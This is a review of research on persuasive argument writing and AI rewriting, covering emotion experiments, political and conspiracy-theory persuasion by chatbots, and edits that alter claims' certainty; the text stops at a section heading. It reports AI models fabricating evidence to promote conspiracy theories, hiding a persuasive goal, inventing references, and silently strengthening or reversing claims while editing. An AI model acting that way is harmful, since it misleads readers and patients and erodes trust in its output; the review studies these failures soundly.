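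Three researchers rated 304 texts from an online debate site from 1 to 3 on qualities including effectiveness, cogency and emotional appeal. Effectiveness correlated strongly with cogency (0.81) and weakly with emotional appeal (0.31). These correlations don't show that logic persuades most readers and emotion doesn't, because the same three people gave every rating, and a text that impressed them could have scored well on everything. They also gave 235 of the texts a middling score for emotional appeal, which left little variation to compare. Finding out what emotion does requires changing the emotion in a text and measuring the effect on readers.

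### How the experiment worked

Chen and Eger took 50 pairs of arguments from each of five sources. Three were sets of parliamentary debates: UK debates on bills about animals and family leave, UK debates on war and migration, and German debates on war and migration. The other two were an English debate website and a collection of German arguments about statements such as "Sharks can get cancer."

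The researchers paired an emotional argument with an unemotional one on the same side of the same question. On the pet bill, for example, one speaker described dogs vanishing from gardens, while another reported more than 12,000 dog thefts between 2018 and 2022.

GPT-4o then wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the plain one. This gave the judges four pairs to compare:

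- the two originals;
- the calmer rewrite and the plain original;
- the emotional original and the more emotional rewrite;
- the two rewrites.

Five people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, which were made from 696 different texts. The judges were students and online workers, and the researchers excluded the 38% of online workers who failed at least two attention checks. For each pair, judges chose the text they found more convincing and the one that stirred stronger emotions in them, and they could call either comparison a tie.

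Chen and Eger looked for changes in which of two different arguments a judge preferred after one was rewritten. If a judge preferred an emotional argument to a plain one, but no longer did once GPT-4o had toned it down, that counted in favour of emotion. No judge compared an argument directly with its own rewrite, because seeing the same points in two tones might have led people to answer according to how much they think emotion ought to count.

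### What people and models found convincing

Rewriting left roughly 54% to 62% of judgments unchanged, depending on the source. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. On the debate website, it helped in around 18% of cases and hurt in about as many. In the German arguments about factual statements, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%.

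Chen and Eger conclude that when emotion has an effect, it helps more often than it hurts. This is a fair summary of the political debates, but if all five sources count equally, the overall advantage is under 2 percentage points. The advantage also varies among the political debates. In the UK debates on war and migration, 56% of judgments stayed the same, 25% favoured emotion and 19% went against it. In the German debates, the figures were 60%, 20% and about 20%. Most of the average advantage therefore seems to come from the bills on animals and family leave, though this calculation is approximate because the figures are rounded.

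Some judgments would probably have changed even without rewriting, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The researchers did not show anyone an unchanged pair a second time, so the size of this effect is unknown. These changes should favour emotion about as often as they count against it, so the gap between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone.

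The method can also miss real effects. A judge who strongly preferred the emotional speech might find the calmer version weaker but still prefer it to the plain argument, and the researchers would record no change. Most judgments stayed the same, so emotion seldom decided which argument won, but it may still have often affected how strongly judges preferred one argument to the other.

Chen and Eger gave the same comparisons to eleven language models, all now old. The models' overall pattern was similar to that of people, with 48% to 68% of their judgments unchanged, but they predicted individual human judgments poorly. On a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about a third, none reached 0.5. Small changes to the instructions also affected the models' judgments. When the sample answer in the prompt criticised an argument for logical fallacies, GPT-3.5 and the smallest model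 began marking emotional arguments down more often than up.

### Did only the emotion change?

To check the rewriting, Chen and Eger had judges pick the more emotional text in each pair, then gave higher emotion scores to the kinds of text picked more often.

| Source | Emotional original | Calmer rewrite | Plain original | More emotional rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bills on animals and family | 0.15 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.27 |
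| UK debates on war and migration | 0.05 | −0.31 | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| German parliamentary debates | 0.32 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| English debate website | −0.06 | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| German factual arguments | −0.38 | −0.46 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

GPT-4o changed emotion in the intended direction every time, but by very different amounts. Toning down the emotion had a large effect on the German debates and hardly any on the German factual arguments. In the factual arguments, judges found the "plain" originals more emotional than the "emotional" ones. The main evidence that emotion can hurt therefore comes from texts to which GPT-4o added a lot of emotion, and it is of little use for predicting what happens when a writer removes emotion.

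In a smaller check on meaning, three online workers compared each of 50 rewrites, a tenth of the total, with its original. They rated the similarity of content at 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences. That is a good average, but a minor difference can still matter to a reader weighing the evidence. Such differences were possible because GPT-4o was told to keep the same topic and stance and a similar style and length, but its instructions did not mention facts.

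In two published examples, changing the emotion also changed the evidence. In a speech about Ukraine, a member of Parliament said that an association of Ukrainians in Britain had received "millions in donations". The calmer version mentions only "financial contributions", which is weaker evidence of public support. In the shark example, the plain original said that scientists had already found cancer in sharks, which is about the best evidence anyone could offer. The more emotional version called sharks the kings of the oceans and left out the finding. Chen and Eger present this as a case in which emotion made an argument less convincing, but the loss of its best evidence could also explain the result.

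The method will overestimate the persuasive effect of emotion if removing emotion also removes supporting detail, because the calmer version will then convince fewer people. It will underestimate the effect if added emotion replaces evidence. A general preference for GPT-4o's prose matters less, because it would help the calmer rewrites as much as the more emotional ones, and the two effects would roughly cancel out.

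In some arguments, no rewrite could separate emotion from content. For example, the distress of losing a dog is the reason for making dog theft a separate crime, so a version without the distress would be a different argument. Where the two can be separated, a stronger test would have a person check every fact in every rewrite and would include rewrites that change the wording but not the emotion, to show how much rewording alone affects people's judgments.

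### Emotional wording and bad reasoning

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tried to hold the reasoning constant by starting with 200 short arguments that were already faulty. One was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. Language models then wrote 800 emotional versions by adding loaded words, a mental picture or a personal story. Three people read each argument, named the type of error if they noticed one, and rated how convincing the argument was.

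Emotional wording made errors in the arguments harder to identify but barely made the arguments more convincing. People's score for naming the error fell by about 14.5%, from 0.56 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. Convincingness rose by 0.04 standard deviations, and the average rating was 1.67 out of 5. The arguments came from teaching materials on fallacies, so their faults were unusually plain, and the effects may differ in ordinary writing.

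This design separates emotion from content better, though not completely. In an earlier check, the rewrites kept the original reasoning 89% of the time, and the researchers then dropped a technique that often disrupted it. But one of their examples of a loaded word changes "People who don't like K-pop are racist" to "People who hate K-pop are racist", which is a claim about a smaller group of people.

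Emotional appeals can be reasonable, as when someone frightens people to warn them that their house is on fire. Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, had 295 people judge whether emotional appeals were justified, given some background on the situation. Their dataset has 1,176 pairs of an argument and a background text. Ratings of justification were most closely linked to whether the appeal was socially acceptable and whether its strength matched the seriousness of the situation. Logical support for the claim had the weakest link, partly because most background texts already supported the claim.

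When two arguments had the same background, the more emotional one received a lower rating for justification in only 21% of cases, so a strong appeal was not a problem in itself. Doubts about the source of the information were a more serious problem and accompanied some of the lowest ratings for proportion.

A rewriting system could try to keep emotion in proportion to the evidence, but it would need a way to check whether it had. Predictions by GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 correlated only 0.31 and 0.35 with people's judgments. The human judges also assumed the background text was true, so a false claim in it could make an emotional appeal seem justified.

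### Programs that write and improve arguments

Before language models could write fluent arguments, researchers built programs that assembled them from existing sentences. The program in El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2019), *Computational Argumentation Synthesis as a Language Modeling Task*, starts with a pool of twenty statements on a topic: four versions of the claim, four opposing points and twelve supporting reasons. It combines five of them into a mainly logical or mainly emotional argument, in three steps:

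1. To select statements, it sorts them into six types according to features such as their emotional words, and finds a likely sequence of types. If the types are *t*₁ to *t*₅, the probability of a sequence is P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × … × P(*t*₅ | *t*₄), where each factor after the first is the chance of one type following another.
2. To order them, it uses a similar model of where people put the claim, the opposing point and the reasons.
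3. To "phrase" the argument, it scores the remaining combinations by how similar in meaning neighbouring statements are, and picks the best. It does not write any new words.

The program learned from 260 arguments that 26 people had put together from such pools. It matched their choices only slightly better than random selection did. For logical arguments, 15% of its pairs of neighbouring statements also appeared in a human version in the same order, compared with 10% for random selection. For emotional arguments, the figures were 20% and 11.5%. No run of three statements matched a human version. Nobody tested whether the program's arguments persuaded readers.

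One of the program's arguments against tuition fees includes the opposing point that it is unjust to make non-academics pay for other people's degrees through taxes. The next sentence says that "this" would prevent poorer people from studying. In the pool of human-written sentences, "this" meant charging fees, but here it seems to mean funding universities through taxes, which turns a reason against fees into a reason for them. The program could not invent facts, because it only used sentences from the pool, but it could still make a reason support the wrong claim.

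In 2023, Gabriella Skitalinskaya and colleagues published claim optimization, a method for improving single claims. It uses a language model to write several versions of a claim and quality scores to choose which to keep. Rewriting even one sentence can change its meaning. "Dog theft causes owners lasting distress" is clearer than "Dog theft is bad", but it adds a reason that the writer never gave. Related work, including *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewrites arguments that are inappropriate in tone.

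In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked language models to improve whole arguments, both student essays and very short arguments. The models shortened the essays by 5% to 37% on average and lengthened the short arguments by about 40%. When two reviewers compared the originals with rewrites by the strongest model, Llama 3.1, they preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, although they agreed with each other on only 66% of the texts.

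Llama's improvements were mostly in the writing. One essay said that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs, and Llama neither explained nor removed this doubtful claim. When an essay cited references, Llama sometimes made up more, which El Baff's program could not do.

Newer systems plan an argument before writing it, much as El Baff's did, but can look up evidence and write their own sentences. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) describes a system that first searches the web for background and profiles the likely readers' beliefs and values. It then plans the argument section by section, giving each one a main task, such as reasoning, stirring emotion, building credibility or presenting evidence. For each section, it notes an objection that readers might raise. After drafting, it scores the result, revises the weakest aspects and keeps the best version.

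Three people ranked arguments on 30 topics and, on average, placed this system above four simpler methods, all using GPT-5-mini. Most of the other evidence comes from GPT-5.4 acting as judge. In the role of a sceptical reader, it rated the system's persuasiveness at 7.75 out of 10, compared with 7.35 for a single prompt. Neither test measured whether the arguments changed anyone's beliefs.

On topics from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, plans with more emotional sections received lower persuasion scores (correlation −0.31). The two other collections of topics showed no reliable relationship. The system plans more emotional sections when it predicts strong resistance, so those arguments may have scored lower because their readers were harder to persuade, rather than because emotion put them off.

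Hu found that the system did worst when it had to argue against well-established evidence. Revision can't supply the evidence such an argument lacks, though it can improve the wording.

### Slogans, drawbacks and the other side

The argument about dog theft is 50 words long. A campaigner might cut it to "A dog is not a phone" for a placard. People could easily repeat this, but it omits the claim, the link and the reply to the objection, so someone who had not heard of the bill would not know what the campaigner wanted. Conditions such as "in most cases" or "in one small trial" also make a line harder to quote. Messages with many factual claims can be very persuasive in political conversations, but few people could recite one afterwards.

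Argument also conflicts with positive sentiment, because an honest case often has to mention a drawback. Suppose a program like Valentino scores an advertisement for the sleep lamp, giving "asleep sooner" 0.5 and "headaches" −0.4 (both invented). Mentioning the headaches lowers the total from 0.5 to 0.1, even if readers trust the advertisement more as a result. A program that maximised this score would leave the headaches out. The essays that Llama 3.1 improved also suggest that text can become more persuasive without becoming more positive. Language models gave them higher scores for persuasiveness, while their average sentiment became slightly less positive.

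Mentioning opposing arguments can make a message more or less persuasive, depending on whether the writer answers them. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999) combined the results of earlier experiments that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also mention opposing points. Two-sided messages that answered those points were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that left them unanswered were slightly less persuasive. In advertising, leaving them unanswered made little difference to persuasion but made the message more credible.

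The ratings that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected are consistent with this. Texts that dealt better with likely objections also scored higher for effectiveness (correlation 0.71), though a writer who answers objections well probably does other things well too. Of the 304 texts, 231 received the lowest score for answering objections and only one received the highest. Its author opposed a ban on plastic water bottles and answered the worry about waste by pointing to compostable bottles.

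A rewriting system could often make an argument more persuasive by adding a reply like that one, but it would need evidence for the reply. If the source text gives none, the system has to look for some or leave the objection unanswered rather than invent a reply. Sellers can also abuse the credibility that comes from admitting a drawback, because they choose which one to admit. A seller who admits in an advertisement that the lamp comes only in white may seem candid, but would still mislead buyers by leaving out the headaches.

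## Political conversations with AI: more facts, lower accuracy

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested many instructions to language models, including telling them to use more facts. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, nineteen models, all now old, argued for 707 political positions. Asking for facts made the models more persuasive, but it made the most persuasive ones less accurate.

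Because these were conversations rather than rewrites, participants could object, the model could answer them, and no source text limited what it could claim. The closest thing to a rewrite was a 200-word message that some participants read instead of conversing with the model. On a 100-point scale, the messages moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did, so a message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked only the conversations, so applying their accuracy results to a single text requires an inference.

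### How the experiments worked

Participants rated their agreement with three statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked to a model for two to ten turns, then rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, adjusting for initial opinions. An effect of 10 points means people ended up 10 points more favourable to the position than they would otherwise have been.

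Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The simplest was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt called for plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. Others called for stories, for appeals to what similar people think, or for "moral reframing", which ties a position to the listener's own values. In "deep canvassing", the model drew out the person's views before arguing.

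The researchers also tried two ways of using past conversations to make models more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The other used a reward model, a separate program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect, regardless of whether the reply was true.

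Finally, some models received personal information, such as the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions their age and political party.

### What made the models more persuasive

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, with Meta's Llama models | 2.32 |
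| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, with Llama models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Information prompt instead of the simplest prompt | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference between them seems to come from how OpenAI trained the later one to behave. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.19 points. The reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Personal information never added more than one point, however the researchers supplied it.

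The information prompt had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest prompt. The next-best prompt beat the simplest one by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest prompt. Those two techniques may still work well when people use them, since listeners might find a program's show of empathy less convincing than a person's.

Information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, best predicted persuasion. Across the eight prompts, density and persuasion had a correlation of 0.77, and each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. With so few prompts, the plausible range for the correlation is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all combinations of model, prompt and training, density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among commercial models.

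The researchers randomised the prompts, though, rather than the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change how well a model connects its reasons to its conclusion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing the amount of information itself. It compared newer models, all using the information prompt, with people, including elite competitive debaters. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half.

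The researchers then made the models write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models became 4.2 points less persuasive, making them as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. This is better evidence that the number of claims matters, although the restriction also changed length and speed.

### How accurate the claims were

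The 2025 experiments used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable claim in each message. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted any score above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also checked 198 messages. Their results correlated with the automated results at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the comparison is less informative about how well the method worked on other models.

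Across 466,769 claims, accuracy averaged 77 out of 100, and 81% of claims counted as accurate. That 81% reflects a lenient threshold, since a claim that scores 55 counts as accurate but may be only partly right.

The averages conceal large differences between prompts. The table gives the share of accurate claims for the two most persuasive models.

| Model | Other prompts | Information prompt | Drop (percentage points) |
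|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% | 14 |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% | 10 |

With the information prompt, this version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Perhaps it ran out of well-established facts and turned to doubtful ones, but the experiments did not test this. Asking for "high-quality" facts did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

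Other methods that increased persuasion also lowered accuracy. The reward model cut the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, and the later GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the earlier one. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Each conversation would contain 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, instead of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That would be over three times as many accurate claims and over seven times as many inaccurate ones.

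Two results show that a model need not be less accurate to be persuasive. Among openly available models that had all received the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations also raised the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points without significantly changing their persuasiveness. GPT-4o had produced many of the conversations available for that training, so the Llama models may have learned to imitate its more careful answers.

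### Whether false claims persuade better

Hackenburg and colleagues tested, across all their conditions, whether conversations with more false claims were more persuasive when the total number of claims was the same. They found no such pattern in any of the three experiments, which is evidence against the idea that the models persuaded people by misleading them.

They also told a large Llama model to make up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt, and its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a drop small enough to be due to chance. This is a weak test because the instruction barely changed how much the model made up. A model that fabricated half its claims might have given a different result.

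Both findings suggest that the false claims were a by-product of producing so many claims. That is only partly reassuring, since false claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones in the contest with debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Listeners hardly noticed the difference between true and false claims. The share of false claims had a correlation of just 0.05 with their sense that the other side had "lied or made things up", and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot.

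Rewarding a system for how well it persuades readers would also favour accuracy to some extent if readers discounted false claims. If they respond equally to true and false claims, whoever builds the system has to measure accuracy separately.

### Requiring accuracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of an accuracy requirement. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

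In one experiment, the researchers allowed GPT-4o to lie. In another, with different participants, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. They measured belief on a 100-point scale.

| | Allowed to lie | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief when arguing for the theory | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief when arguing against it | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| False claims when arguing for it | 22.8% | 5.9% |
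| False claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The requirement not to lie cut the model's ability to promote a theory by almost two-thirds, but made little difference to its ability to argue against one. Part of the fall came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it could lie.

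Accuracy mattered a lot here, although false claims gave no extra advantage in the political conversations. This is probably because most policies have plenty of accurate evidence on both sides, so a model can replace a false claim with a true one, while a false conspiracy theory has much less accurate evidence to support it. The number of relevant claims per conversation barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0, so the model was still supplying information, but that information apparently did less for its case.

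The remaining effect shows the limits of checking claims one at a time. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues propose that the model emphasised suggestive facts, left out context and placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false. The lamp advertisement that stopped before mentioning the headaches misled buyers in the same way.

A fourth experiment compared newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and on average those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. The other three models usually complied.

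| Model | Rise in belief when promoting the theory (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 88.6% |

Claude, the most persuasive of the three models, made the fewest false claims. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that accuracy made Claude more persuasive, but it fits poorly with the idea that lying more makes a persuader more effective.

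Corrections also worked well. After GPT-4o had promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims and lowered belief by 15 points, to slightly below its starting level. Readers of a misleading advertisement, however, rarely get a correction right away.

### A newer model with the same prompt

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, using the information prompt and fact-checking method from the 2025 experiments. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points among those who received no warning about the chatbot. Across the whole experiment, 95.7% of the 12,681 claims counted as accurate.

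High persuasion and high accuracy can therefore go together, even with the prompt that had previously reduced accuracy the most. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that their model made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and suggest that newer models may supply more information without the same loss of accuracy. But that average includes models whose prompts did not ask for facts. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra made between eight and nine, in shorter conversations. Some of the improvement in accuracy may come from making fewer claims.

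The experiment mainly tested warnings. Labeling the chatbot as AI made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. Showing people its actual instructions, including the one to hide its persuasive goal, cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points and led them to view the campaign's methods as less acceptable. But this safeguard also makes people less responsive to accurate information.

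### Where more facts do not help

The amount of information matters less in some settings. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had models try to talk 2,193 Americans out of conspiracy theories they believed, and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the model to avoid evidence and reasoning, not when they halved the length of its replies or replaced the conversation with a single message.

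The single-message result is encouraging for anyone writing a fixed text, and differs from the political experiments, in which conversation had a clear advantage. However, the model wrote each message for one person, after that person had explained why they believed the theory. A few facts that answer a reader's reasons may persuade as well as a long list, but the writer of an advertisement or leaflet has to guess those reasons.

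Facts also seem less effective at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions. The information prompt was among the best at increasing support for a petition's aims, but in the second experiment it was the worst of eight at getting signatures, raising signing by 16 percentage points compared with an average of 20 for the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, the effect on opinions was not reliably related to the effect on signing. The models changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, and increased signing mostly among people who already did. A rewriter trying to get supporters to act may therefore gain little from adding evidence.

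All these figures come from paid participants, and most were measured minutes after the conversation. When researchers contacted participants in the contest with debaters again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) estimates that a single open conversation about universal basic income would have changed the votes of 21% of people, whereas eight weeks of covert persuasion would have changed about 1%, which could be due to chance.

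### What this means for a rewriting system

The source sentence about the sleep lamp contains only a handful of facts, and a rewriting system instructed to persuade with many would use them up in a line or two. It could then search for more evidence, repeat itself or make something up, and readers might find invented facts as convincing as real ones.

Adding a fact changes what a text claims, even if the fact is true. If the system found a second trial of the lamp and cited it correctly, the rewrite would be accurate but would claim more than its source. A writer might welcome that in an advertisement, but not in a summary of the first trial. The system therefore needs instructions on whether it may add facts, and it should cite a checkable source for each one it adds.

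## AI editing that changes what a text claims

A language model can change a text's claims even when nobody asks it to persuade readers or add facts, and a request to polish the prose may be enough to cause this.

### Essays revised by people and by models

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models revised the same 86 essays from the ArgRewrite-v2 collection. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, three small models that are now old. They tried five kinds of instruction (general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completion and expansion), with and without the expert's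 comments.

To measure the changes, they turned each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Clark and colleagues used to compare the meanings of sentences. The students' revisions moved the embeddings a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the students' essays.

The models also changed the vocabulary more than the students did. On a measure that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and Claude's general revisions averaged 0.48. In general revisions, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones, while the students changed their use of words in each category of emotion by less than about 5%. The paper's introduction overstates the models' increases as a rough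 doubling. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, which made the essays less personal.

The instruction for minimal edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which encourages a model to reword every sentence. Claude replaced even more vocabulary under this instruction than in its general revisions. The instruction may therefore help explain the result that looks most worrying, that the embeddings moved a long way even for minimal edits.

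Asking a model to revise for grammar is a better test of light editing. Without the expert's comments, this request produced an average shift of 0.04 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.35 and 0.24 for "minimal" edits. The shifts were larger when the models also received the comments. Some of the comments concerned claims and evidence, so a model that changed the argument may have been following the expert's advice.

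Even so, one of the published grammar edits mistakenly reversed a student's reasoning. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude dropped "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", from which the conclusion no longer follows.

In another example, GPT-5 mini kept the student's conclusion but made the case more one-sided. The student had listed four objections to self-driving cars and written that both sides made valid points. The revision replaced all of this with a remark that the technology is imperfect. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models pushed essays towards supporting self-driving cars, but they base this on reading examples and did not count how many essays changed sides.

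The figures on stance come from a separate experiment in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini, and another model classified the finished essays. Neutral essays were about 69% more common among people who had the model write much of the text than among those without access to it. The heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience.

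Participants chose how much to use the model, though, and people with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them. The result is also about drafting rather than editing. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as other participants, so satisfaction is poor evidence that a model has kept a writer's meaning.

### How often certainty changes

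An embedding shift does not show which claims have changed. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at changes in certainty. They had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, one sentence at a time. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain, without being told which was the original.

| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty |
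|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 38% to 64% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44% to 75% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24% to 38% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 13% to 27% |

Most models made sentences more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. Exceptions included Llama 3.3, which more often lowered the certainty of radiology sentences. With repeated paraphrasing, the share of radiology sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five.

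These percentages include slight changes, and human judges agreed only weakly about which of two sentences was more certain. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical human judge did, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single judgment.

Better instructions helped only partly. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty. Across the five models, this reduced the share of changed news rewrites from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but someone reading a single altered sentence would still get the wrong level of certainty.

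Hedges are words such as "possible" that limit how certain a claim is, and removing them matters most when readers act on the claim. A "possible" diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on summarising 1,200 clinical documents or rewriting them for patients. When the models still mentioned a condition, they kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five mentions into definite statements. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty raised the best rate of preserved certainty to 63%. These figures are approximate because the rules used to find expressions of certainty in the source documents were about 82% accurate.

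Putting a result in the present tense, as in the quotable version of the lamp trial, can also broaden the range of people or situations it covers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* treats past-tense results as narrower because they refer to a particular sample.

### Changes that automated checkers miss

A developer might use a second model to catch such errors. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested this approach by planting errors. One passage described a mineral sample containing "roughly 1.5 percent water" by weight, and Kaliutau changed "roughly" to "exactly", adding precision without a new measurement. A true value of 1.49 percent would fit the original but contradict the altered version.

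The test used 80 short passages, each with one planted change. The change concerned possibility in 40 passages (such as "may" becoming "will"), frequency or quantity in 29 (such as "some streams" becoming "all streams"), and precision in 11. Google's Gemma 4 31B then reworded the rest of each passage but had to copy the sentence with the planted change exactly.

Four models compared the original with the altered passage, once with only the planted change and once with the surrounding text rewritten too. They should have rejected both. Because both versions contain the same planted change, a difference in approval cannot come from one set of planted changes being harder to spot. In a third condition, the models judged the rewritten passages again using a checklist of changes to look for, including changes in certainty, frequency, scope and cause.

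| Model judging the passages | Approved with only the planted change | Approved after wider rewriting | Approved after wider rewriting, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Every approval in the table is an error. Rewriting the surrounding text made all four models much more likely to accept the same altered sentence. No model approved a planted change before the rewriting and then rejected it afterward.

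A likely reason is that a single changed word stands out when everything else is identical, but is easier to overlook among dozens of harmless differences. In one case, though, DeepSeek noticed the change and still approved it. It rejected a simple edit that changed "often" to "always" in "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", but approved a wider rewrite that made the same change, which it described as minor.

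Gemma received only the altered passage, so its rewrite could fit the altered claim. In one case, the planted change made an approximate ratio exact, and Gemma also made a tentative inference definite. A review of 24 rewrites found possible further changes in 20. These should have given the judges more reasons to reject the passages, but approvals rose. In another passage, however, the rewrite gave an exception to "always", which made the planted change less clear. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole rewrite and cannot isolate the effect of making the context fit the altered claim.

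The checklist is cheap and worked well, but it may be too strict. Judges using it had to reject any passage that added or dropped a claim, so some may have rejected a passage without noticing the planted change. Kaliutau included no faithful full rewrites, so nobody knows how many the checklist would wrongly reject.

The errors were deliberate, so the approval rates do not measure how often ordinary editing introduces errors. The judges were smaller models, and the strongest models available in late 2026 may do better.

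### Three tests of meaning preservation

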